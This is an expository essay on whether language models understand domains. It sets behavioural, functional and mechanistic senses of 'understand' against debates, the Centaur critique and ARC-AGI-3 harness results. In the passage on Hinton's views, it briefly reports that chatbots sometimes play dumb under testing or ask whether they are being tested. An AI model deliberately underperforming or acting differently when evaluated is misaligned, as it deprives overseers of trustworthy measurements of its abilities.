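# What it means to say that a language model understands a domain

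## How the word "understand" is used in arguments about language models

A large language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are now good enough in many subjects that researchers, companies and journalists argue over whether the models understand what they produce. They disagree, for example, about whether a model that explains a clause in a lease understands contract law, or whether one that solves a mechanics problem understands physics. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) ties this argument to the practical question of how far people can trust machines to drive cars, diagnose diseases or teach children.

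Much of the disagreement about whether language models understand comes from the word "understand". Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model understands, because one means that it gives right answers and the other means that a certain kind of process goes on inside it. They may also be talking about understanding different things, such as English sentences or the world.

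### What a language model is and how engineers train it

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with three identification numbers. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can think of as encoding the token's possible meanings. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier in the passage. The model finally converts the result into a probability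 for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, govern these steps, and training sets them. In the first stage, pre-training, engineers feed the model enormous amounts of text from websites and books and have it predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity to make small is

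$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is the model's average surprise at what came next. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the penalty at that point is 0.69; if it gave that token one chance in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. An optimisation procedure then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave radio listeners a homely version in February 2026, on WBUR's *Brainwaves*. After "this morning for breakfast, I ate", a trained model should give a bowl of oatmeal a high probability and a pile of children's blocks a very low one.

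The pre-training objective has no term for truth or understanding. Training keeps whatever lowers the penalty, and there may be several ways to lower it. A model can complete "the highest tides, at new and full moon, are called" with "spring tides" because the phrase is common in its training data. Stock phrases are little use for predicting a column of tide heights for a harbour that is not in that data, and something closer to a calculation from the positions of the Moon and the Sun would do better. Pre-training can produce either, so nobody can tell from the objective alone which a given model has learned. Keller and Eisenmann think that much scepticism about models rests on inferring mere memorisation from a simple training objective, and they reject that inference. They point out that engineers know the hardware, the code and the objective in full but still fail to predict from these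 what a trained model will be able to do.

After pre-training alone, a model continues texts but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Later training supplies that tendency. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on formatted examples of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of output they rate highly. In reasoning training, the model learns to produce intermediate tokens before its answer, which improves its results on logic tasks. Mitchell told the WBUR audience that these later stages, too, are simple training on predicting the next word. That description fits instruction tuning well enough, but it fits human feedback less well, because the target there is what people prefer rather than the next word of an existing text. A chatbot of 2026 still produces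 one token at a time, but "it only predicts the next word" describes the form of its output better than it describes its training. Many of the strongest models also take in images, sound and video, converted into tokens, which matters for older arguments about systems given only text.

### A sentence, a domain, and why something is so

People speak of understanding a sentence, a subject, or why something happens. Mitchell's 2021 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, discusses a kind of test item that researchers built for the first of these: "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full." The test-taker has to say what was full. Changing the last word to "empty" changes the answer from the cup to the bottle. Someone who gets both versions right has understood the sentence at least far enough to know what "it" refers to.

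A domain is a subject matter with its own objects, facts and rules, such as planetary motion, chess, contract law or the tides. Understanding why something is so is narrower than understanding a domain and is usually part of it. An example is understanding why most coasts have two high tides a day. The Moon pulls the water on the near side of the Earth harder than it pulls the Earth's centre, and the centre harder than the water on the far side. The ocean therefore bulges on both sides, and a coast turns through both bulges in a little over a day.

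These objects are easy to conflate, and people sometimes do so on purpose. Mitchell argues in the same column that nobody can understand "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower" without knowing what such vehicles are and that one can pass another. If she is right, understanding a language includes understanding a great deal about the world, and each mistake a model makes about traffic or gravity is evidence against its understanding of English. Mitchell and Krakauer distinguish two abilities that the phrase "language understanding" covers. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to produce fluent, grammatical language, and nobody now disputes that language models have it. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language robustly in the real world.

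Understanding a domain seems to take more than knowing many facts about it. A clerk who has memorised this year's tide tables for every port in Europe knows thousands of facts about tides, but it seems wrong to say that she understands tides. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, list several accounts that philosophers have given of what understanding requires. On causal accounts, the clerk lacks a grasp of what depends on what, so she cannot say what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. (The lunar tide would be about an eighth as strong, because the tide-raising pull falls with the cube of the distance.) Other philosophers describe understanding as a cluster of abilities that carry over to new cases, and the clerk cannot predict next year's tides. Others stress connections, and she has never noticed that the big tides in her tables occur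 around the new and full moon. A last group stresses unification, which means replacing many entries with a few rules from which they follow.

Philosophers disagree about which of these is central, but the clerk fails on all of them for much the same reason. Understanding a domain means having its facts organised by how they depend on one another, well enough to settle new cases, and more tables would not help her do this. Because someone can grasp these dependencies in part, this kind of understanding comes in degrees, unlike knowing the height of tomorrow's tide at Brest.

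### Three senses, and a model that answers questions about tides

Suppose a user asks a language model when in the month tides are highest, and it replies that they peak around new moon and full moon, when the Sun and Moon pull along the same line. Does the model understand tides?

In the behavioural sense, a model understands a domain if it gives the right responses over a wide enough range of questions and tasks. One good reply proves little, since an encyclopedia also contains correct sentences about tides. An examiner would ask the model several hundred questions about tides and count the right answers. This test can mislead if the range of questions is too narrow, because the model might rely on a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right answers in familiar cases without following the rule that makes them right. For example, the heuristic "full moon, big tide" doesn't predict the big tides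 at new moon, but an examiner who asks only about full moons won't discover this.

In the functional sense, a system understands a domain if it can use what it has learned for new purposes, whatever the system is made of. An examiner tests this by setting a practical problem instead of asking for facts. For example, a yacht has run aground at high water two days after the full moon, and the examiner asks when the crew can expect to float it off. The question does not mention spring tides, but a model that can use what it has learned will work out that the next high waters will be lower than this one, falling for about a week and then rising again towards the new moon, so the crew probably faces a wait of two weeks. The evidence is still behaviour, and the border with the behavioural sense is not sharp. But a person who uses the word functionally wants to show an ability that carries over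 to purposes nobody trained the system for, and a long record of right answers to standard questions does not show that.

In the mechanistic sense, a model understands a domain if it produces answers through internal structures that match the structure of the domain. The examiner now looks inside the model, which is easier than looking inside a person because she can read every number in it. She looks for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable entities or properties, and in particular for one that tracks the phase of the Moon. If she finds one, she can change it from "full" to "half" and see whether the model starts to predict weak tides. If it does, the model uses a representation of the Moon to produce its answer. If the answer stays the same, the model produced it some other way, perhaps by recalling a phrase. Researchers use the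 term "world model" for internal representations that follow the states of a domain and how they change, and that the model uses to produce its answers.

A system can understand a domain in one sense of the word and not in another. A gigantic lookup table that happened to hold all the examiner's questions would pass in the behavioural sense but be useless to the crew of the yacht. The reverse is also possible, though less obvious. Queloz and Beckmann describe language models as collections of many mechanisms working in parallel, and note that a model may give a disappointing answer because other signals drowned out a sound procedure. Such a model would have the right structure inside and still get the tide wrong.

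### What particular speakers have meant

A 2010 promotion for Watson, the IBM system that became known for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, claimed that "Watson understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity." Quanta Magazine reprinted the line eleven years later as a warning. Watson was not a language model in the present sense, and Mitchell treats it as the end of an older approach in which programmers tried to code by hand the knowledge a machine would need. The advertisement is about language, and the natural way to read it is as a claim about behaviour, which can be judged by Watson's answers. IBM then took the system into medicine, where one study found that it proposed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The claim therefore failed by its own standard, and quiz questions had been too narrow a range to establish it.

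On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California hosted a debate on the question between Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors had popularised the term "stochastic parrot" for systems that reproduce the form of language without its meaning. Bubeck, of OpenAI, had been lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. *Parrots vs. Sparks* (Computer History Museum, 2025) summarises their arguments.

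Bender argued that training shows a model only the forms of words, not how speakers use them in a particular context, and that a chatbot's output makes sense because the reader makes sense of it. She also held that judging a system by its text responses to text mainly tests how closely it fits its training data. She therefore rejected the behavioural sense outright. She thought models lacked something that fits none of the three senses and is closer to grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. Her demand that the relevant data be open should still trouble anyone who relies on behaviour, because without that data an examiner cannot tell a new question from one that was in the model's training data with its answer.

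Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He granted that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to measure progress in the field, do not show understanding, and held that a person can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it goes. This is still the behavioural sense, with a human questioner in place of a fixed test. He then suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them to understand more things. That is a different question, because a good textbook can help its readers to understand tides without understanding tides itself. By the end he was calling the models both parrot and spark, and describing understanding as a continuum. Neither of the two accepted a high test score as proof of understanding.

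Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the most prominent scientist to say flatly that models understand. In an interview about the award (*Geoffrey Hinton*, Nobel Prize), he hoped it would make him more credible when he says "these things really do understand what they're saying". That statement fits any of the senses of "understand". He was more specific in a lecture on 2 June 2025. According to its abstract (*Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, University of Bristol), today's models "understand language in much the same way as we do". He bases this on a language model from 1985 that was small enough for a person to see what it had learned. From its errors in predicting the next word, it learned to turn each word into a pattern of active features and to use interactions between those features to predict the features of the following word.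 It stored no sentences, but it could complete sentences it had not seen. Hinton presents today's large models as its descendants.

This is a strong mechanistic claim because it is about people as well as machines. The 1985 model supports part of it by showing that next-word prediction can produce organised internal features rather than a store of sentences. It cannot show what a network many orders of magnitude larger has learned, and the further claim that human brains work in much the same way needs evidence about brains.

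At an event in Toronto later that June, Hinton argued for a different claim, that models have subjective experience. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) records the reply of his former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, that such systems are "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". A year later, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton said of the models, "I believe they're already conscious." His evidence was that chatbots sometimes play dumb under testing or ask whether they are being tested, and that researchers who report this write that the model was "aware". He was inferring consciousness from behaviour and the everyday use of a word. A person could reject that inference and still accept everything in the Bristol abstract about features.

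Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that language models understand, answered one of these interviews in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*. He objected that similar answers from a person and a machine don't show that both reached them in the same way, and that one has to study how each produces its answers. In his view, a language model effectively memorises the internet, while a person builds a mental model through experience. Judging by the Bristol lecture, Hinton agrees that understanding depends on internal mechanisms, but the two disagree about what those mechanisms are in a language model. The disagreement is useful because researchers can investigate those mechanisms.

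Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, is more hesitant. In an undated letter to his readers, *Does AI Understand the World?*, he says he has avoided the question because no widely agreed scientific test separates real understanding from the appearance of it. He still concludes that models understand the world to some extent. His main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal activity appeared to capture the current position on the board. Like Hinton, Ng uses "understand" mechanistically, but he applies it to the world, whereas Hinton applied it to language. Ng also makes a functional argument. A model tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to explain unless the model understands something. He has "little doubt"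 that models trained on human text build world models as Othello-GPT did, but this is a conjecture.

### An even split in 2022, and the questions behind it

In a 2022 survey of active researchers in natural-language processing, 51% of the 480 respondents agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed, as Mitchell and Krakauer report. The result is now mainly of historical interest, partly because so many models are no longer trained on text alone. It is also hard to interpret, because respondents had to decide for themselves what "some nontrivial sense" meant. A researcher who thought of behaviour could agree and one who thought of grounding could disagree, even if they made the same predictions about what future models would do.

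In the same review, Mitchell and Krakauer show how the field's vocabulary had already biased the argument. Researchers had given their tests names like "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding", as if nothing could do well on them without understanding. One of these tests involved choosing which of two statements was consistent with an argument. For example, given an argument that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, the options were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that the mere presence of certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the data to remove such cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

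This leads Mitchell and Krakauer to worry more generally that, for models trained on billions or trillions of words, any test may contain correlations that no human has spotted. The caution is fair, but it is too strong as an argument against understanding. Undetected correlations are always possible, so no score, however high, could count as evidence of understanding.

In their account, people have concepts that models lack. These concepts are internal models of things, situations and causes, and they let a person generalise, reason about what would have happened otherwise, intervene to test a guess, and explain the result to somebody else. In 2023 they judged that the systems of the day lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs of them. That judgement concerned models like GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and is now dated. Keller and Eisenmann cite newer models' gold-medal-level performance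 in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that require much more than fluent phrasing.

The review's closing questions have lasted better. The first is whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in language models, because associations among words are not associations between words and experience. Bender argues that it is. The second is whether models, even without physical experience, build something like the concept-based mental models that people have. Ng and Marcus give opposite answers. The third is whether, if models build no such thing, their vast systems of correlations could still yield abilities "functionally equivalent to human understanding". Anyone who answers yes is using "understanding" in the functional sense, and Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether the correlations should then still be called shortcuts. They lean towards allowing several kinds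 of understanding, with machines better suited to problems that need huge quantities of recorded knowledge, and people to problems where knowledge is scarce and the causal mechanisms are strong.

### Three camps

Queloz and Beckmann sort the participants by how they use the word. "Anthropomorphisers" readily apply it to language models, and the examples include Bubeck's 2023 paper. "Deflationists" reject it and prefer to speak of matrix multiplication, statistics or pattern-matching. Examples include Bender, Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky. "Indifferentists" think the question does not matter as long as the outputs are what people want. Few people defend this position in print, but more act on it.

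The labels are useful but fit some people badly. According to the Computer History Museum's account of the 2025 debate, Bubeck said that anthropomorphising chatbots is "not great" and that the field needs a better vocabulary. Ng writes half his letter as an indifferentist who would rather be coding. The labels also don't show which sense of "understand" a person has in mind. Hinton would presumably belong in the first camp with Bubeck, but Hinton argues from features inside a network and Bubeck from conversation with it, so a finding that undermined one argument might not affect the other.

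Queloz and Beckmann want to adapt the concept of understanding to the way these models work, which sets them apart from all three positions. They argue that anyone who has to rely on a model needs some version of the concept. Their example against indifference is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient, receives an intriguing diagnosis and has to decide how far to trust it. The model may have scored 95% on a benchmark of medical cases, but she asked because this case is unusual, and she can't tell which past cases resemble it without knowing what the disease is. So she wants to know whether the model has grasped how causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is repeating medical language.

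The example is persuasive for people in her position. It is less persuasive when a user can easily check the output, as a programmer can by running the code against a good set of tests. The indifferentist has a stronger argument in those cases.

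## Understanding judged by behaviour alone

To apply the behavioural sense of "understand", an examiner has to fix the range of questions, the standard for a right response, the conditions of the test (such as whether the candidate may keep notes) and how reliable the candidate must be. The usual benchmark for reliability is a competent person. By that benchmark, a system understands tides if, under those conditions, it would answer questions from that range correctly at least as often as a person who understands tides.

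The criterion concerns how the model would answer every question in the range, but an examiner sees its answers to only a sample. Suppose she draws 300 questions at random and the model gets them all right. A model that erred on 1% of the range would do this only about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This conclusion applies only to the range she sampled from.

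### Why behaviour might be enough

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known case for judging machines by behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

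Turing expected the objection that a machine could produce the right words without thinking. He answered that nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts. Someone who rejects conversation as evidence that a machine thinks has no better evidence that other people do, so to be consistent he would have to doubt that they think too. People avoid this by adopting the polite convention that everyone thinks. Turing added that examiners already use a version of his game in oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet it has written. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

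This is a good argument against demanding a kind of proof from machines that we never ask of people. It is weaker as a claim that the evidence is equally good in both cases. An examiner knows that a student has a human memory and has read only a few books on the subject, so a good answer is unlikely to be a memorised reply to that very question. The examiner can't assume this about a language model, which is one reason tests designed for people can mislead researchers who apply them to models.

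Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, went further and offered an account of what it is to have a mental state. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he compared ways of predicting what a thing will do. One could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but an opponent has no time to do either during a game. She does better to treat the computer as something that knows the rules, wants to win and will pick a good move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if it predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have those beliefs and desires. He saw the danger that this test would attribute beliefs to every object. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this doesn't help anyone predict anything about the lectern that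 they couldn't predict from its weight.

On Dennett's view, a model understands tides if assuming that it understands them predicts its answers better than simpler assumptions do. One simpler assumption is that the model repeats common phrases about tides. An examiner can compare the two assumptions by asking questions for which they predict different answers, such as what would happen to the tides if the Moon were twice as far away. The kinds of errors matter as well as the number. Someone who understands tides may make an arithmetic mistake, but she won't say that the Moon's distance makes no difference. Two models with the same score could therefore differ in how well the assumption of understanding predicts their answers.

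### Ned Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block published the standard counterexample to the behavioural view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first put the view in its best form, as a claim about the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever an interrogator says, so that one lucky conversation would not count. He then imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length and store them all in a machine. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described much the same machine in 1956.

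A rough calculation gives an idea of the table's size. Suppose that the interrogator sends $k = 10$ messages of $w = 20$ words each, and that at each word she has on average $b = 10$ sensible choices. The machine needs only one good reply at each point, but it must have one ready for everything she might type. The number of entries is about

$$N = b^{wk} = 10^{200}.$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Ten choices per word is a generous assumption, but even with two, the table would need $2^{200}$ entries, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, which is roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth.

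Defenders of the behavioural criterion reply that no such table could exist, so anything that can hold a real conversation must work in some other way. Dennett argued along these lines in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), where he held that even a short unrestricted conversation was a severe test, because nothing could pass it without also being able to do many other intelligent things. Block replies that the table only has to be possible in principle. If the criterion is meant to define understanding, it has to hold in every possible case, including cases that physics rules out. Similarly, it would be wrong to define a widow as a woman who wears black, even in a village where all the widows wear black and nobody else does.

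Block's rejoinder counts against defining understanding by behaviour, at least for anyone who shares his judgement about the table. A determined behaviourist could reply that people have no reliable intuitions about an object bigger than the universe, though it is hard to see why more rows should turn looking things up into understanding them. Behaviour can still be evidence of understanding, just as the villager can still pick out the widows by their clothes. Block himself concluded only that some internal structures do not produce intelligence, not that just one kind does.

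A language model is too small to contain the table. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it can't store a reply for every possible conversation. It must work out its replies from something far more compact, though that could still be a large collection of heuristics.

### Benchmarks that reward memory and heuristics

A lookup table is impossible for open conversation but very easy to build for a fixed list of questions, since a benchmark of 300 questions needs only 300 entries. Engineers don't build such tables on purpose, but a model may memorise a benchmark's questions and answers in pre-training if they are on the web. Researchers call this contamination, and it can greatly inflate a score. For example, a model that has memorised 60% of the items on a four-option test and guesses at the rest will score about 70%, because a quarter of its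 guesses will be right. That 70% would be a badly wrong estimate of how much of the subject the model has mastered.

The usual precaution is to keep the questions secret. For its ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Secrecy protects against memorised answers, but not against heuristics that also work on the secret questions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives an example from reading-comprehension tests. The option "All above choices are correct" is often right in those tests, and models fine-tuned (trained further) on them came to favour it even where it was wrong. A secret test by the same question-writers would probably have the same pattern, so this habit would raise scores there too.

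One way to detect such a heuristic is to remove the information needed to answer properly. If a model still does well on reading questions without the passage, it was not relying on the passage. Liu and Ding apply this method to a model whose makers had presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

### The Centaur dispute

Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in plain language. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the collection holds more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people, on matters from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. Centaur's task was to predict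 each participant's next choice. They scored it with the same kind of penalty that pre-training uses, which is larger when the model gave the actual choice a lower probability.

According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Psychologists build those models by hand for particular tasks. Centaur also did well on participants and some tasks that were not in its training data.

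Liu and Ding tested it on the four tasks where it had matched people best. In one of them, participants see trees that vary in leafiness and branchiness and have to learn which kind grows well in which of two gardens. They press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Centaur's normal input has the instructions first and then a record of the session, with each tree, each key press and the points that followed. Liu and Ding changed this input in several ways:

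| What Centaur received | Result on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| The session record without the instructions | Better than the cognitive models on all four |
| The session record after a false instruction always to output J | Better than the cognitive models on all four |
| Only the sequence of key presses | Better than the cognitive models on two |

If Centaur had followed the false instruction, it would have predicted J every time and matched people's choices badly. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate key presses. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had reached a similar view. They found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models without any task information, and that it did worse on some tasks when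 they removed the history of choices.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a simpler version of the experiment, in which the new instruction was "Please choose option A" and Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. This makes the result sound more damning than it is, because Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted human choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Centaur was trained to predict participants, and in the false-instruction test the session record showed a participant who was plainly not pressing J every time. A model that understood the instruction perfectly would recognise that this person was ignoring it and keep predicting from the record. We would therefore expect the old predictions to persist both in a model that understood nothing and in one that understood the instruction and its task.

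The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss, because that input leaves nothing about the task to understand. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks in that test, but this partly reflects a weakness in those models, which may make little use of people's tendency to repeat themselves. Liu and Ding also report that Centaur's predictions were significantly better with the original input than with any altered version on all four tasks. Centaur was therefore getting something from the parts they removed, though they suggest that the original input may simply have looked more like its training data.

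Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's questions about the critique before the article appeared. The closest thing to a defence is *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, by Oh and Gobet (2026), who were not involved in building Centaur. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and divided the input into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices. The strongest form of the critique is that all the information Centaur uses is already in the past choices. A subtler form is that the model relies on the recurring layout of the record and ignores the content of the entries. To test this, Oh and Gobet kept the layout and the choices but replaced the details of each stimulus and outcome with generic placeholders. Across about thirty experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, by their measure, and left them predicting worse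 than chance. These models were evidently using what the participants saw and what happened to them. Some of them predict people about as well as Centaur does, so it would be surprising if Centaur worked in a completely different way, but Oh and Gobet did not run this test on Centaur itself.

They also tried their models on eighteen experiments from outside the training collection. All fourteen models did better than the best ordinary model not fine-tuned on human choices when the experiments were familiar, but only three did on the new ones. The first set of scores alone would have made the fourteen look nearly interchangeable. Behavioural tests can reveal this kind of limit if somebody widens the range of questions.

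The critics have shown that a good fit to people's choices is poor evidence that a model understands its instructions, because much of the fit survives without the instructions. They have not shown that Centaur uses only shortcuts, and Oh and Gobet's results make that unlikely. A more basic objection to the original claim is that a model can predict human choices without being a model of human thought. It can predict that someone will plant the leafy tree, for example, without wanting the tree to grow. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a human mind had produced them.

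### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The third ARC-AGI benchmark, which the foundation released in March 2026, was an attempt to prevent both memorised answers and familiar heuristics. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a capable human newcomer finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

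$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. This makes blind trial and error almost worthless. People could solve all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% at the launch.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the unpublished games, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. The two scores also come from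 different settings for how much the model reasons, but at the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with the same two features switched on. The foundation's harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that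 every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them. His objection is well founded, because The Decoder also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a special harness and 0% on one that was new to it. Most of the understanding behind the 97.1% presumably came from the people who built the harness.

Which of Astra's scores measures its understanding of the games? The same trained network produced both, so the gap can't come from a difference in what training taught it. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her own notes to go on would also play worse. The 99.9% matters more to someone deciding whether to use the system, because customers get the version that keeps its reasoning between moves. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not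 the model* warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the second figure comes from the standard harness. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for a few months.

These scores show that a language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. At its highest effort setting, and with the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not relying on brute force. But the games are small, and their rules never change or involve chance. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A model could do this well in closed games and still do badly on contract law, where two competent lawyers may disagree about what the rules are.

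### From performance to general intelligence

Other researchers think the record as a whole already supports the much bigger conclusion that AI has human-level general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), defines general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with human beings as the model for what is sufficient. Chen, Belkin and colleagues propose a series of increasingly demanding tests instead of a single decisive one. In Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, the first level is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific work that few people ever do. They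 judge that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough because most people never reach the third.

Chen and colleagues write about intelligence rather than understanding, but they argue as Turing did. We credit other people with general intelligence on behavioural evidence, they say, so we should do the same for machines. They accuse sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at the next task of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This criticism is fair when sceptics keep changing the test, but it has less force against those who objected from the start to inferring a mental process from results, because they never said a higher score would convince them.

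Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes this objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that saying it knows the law is a further inference. He also argues that such evaluations are circular, because engineers build these systems to produce the outward signs of intelligence and then evaluate them with the same tests they used to build them.

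Taken literally, the charge is not quite right. A circular argument assumes its own conclusion, and nobody has to assume that a model is intelligent in order to train it on exam questions. The real trouble is that training for a test makes the result weaker evidence. Let $U$ stand for the claim that a model understands a domain and $E$ for a high score on a test. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\text{not } U \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

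The last fraction measures how much the score should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model with understanding would get a high score 80% of the time. If a model without it would do so only 5% of the time, a high score multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by 16. If the developers have drilled the model on similar questions, so that it would get a high score 60% of the time without understanding, the score multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. Someone who thinks understanding is just reliable performance over the full range can accept this reasoning too, since a model drilled on one kind of question may fail on the others.

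The best answer to Salvaggio, then, is to judge models by tests that their makers did not have while building them. Students practise on past papers, but their exam results are not circular if the exam questions are new. The charge of circularity also has more force for some kinds of test than others. Training from human feedback rewards answers that people like, so a test that depends on impressing a human judge, as Turing's does, is very close to what the engineers were training for. It is much harder to produce a valid proof just by learning what people like. Salvaggio concedes something similar about programming, where code either runs or doesn't. He also objects that current systems do not even behave as if they know the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth, which suggests that he gives behaviour some weight.

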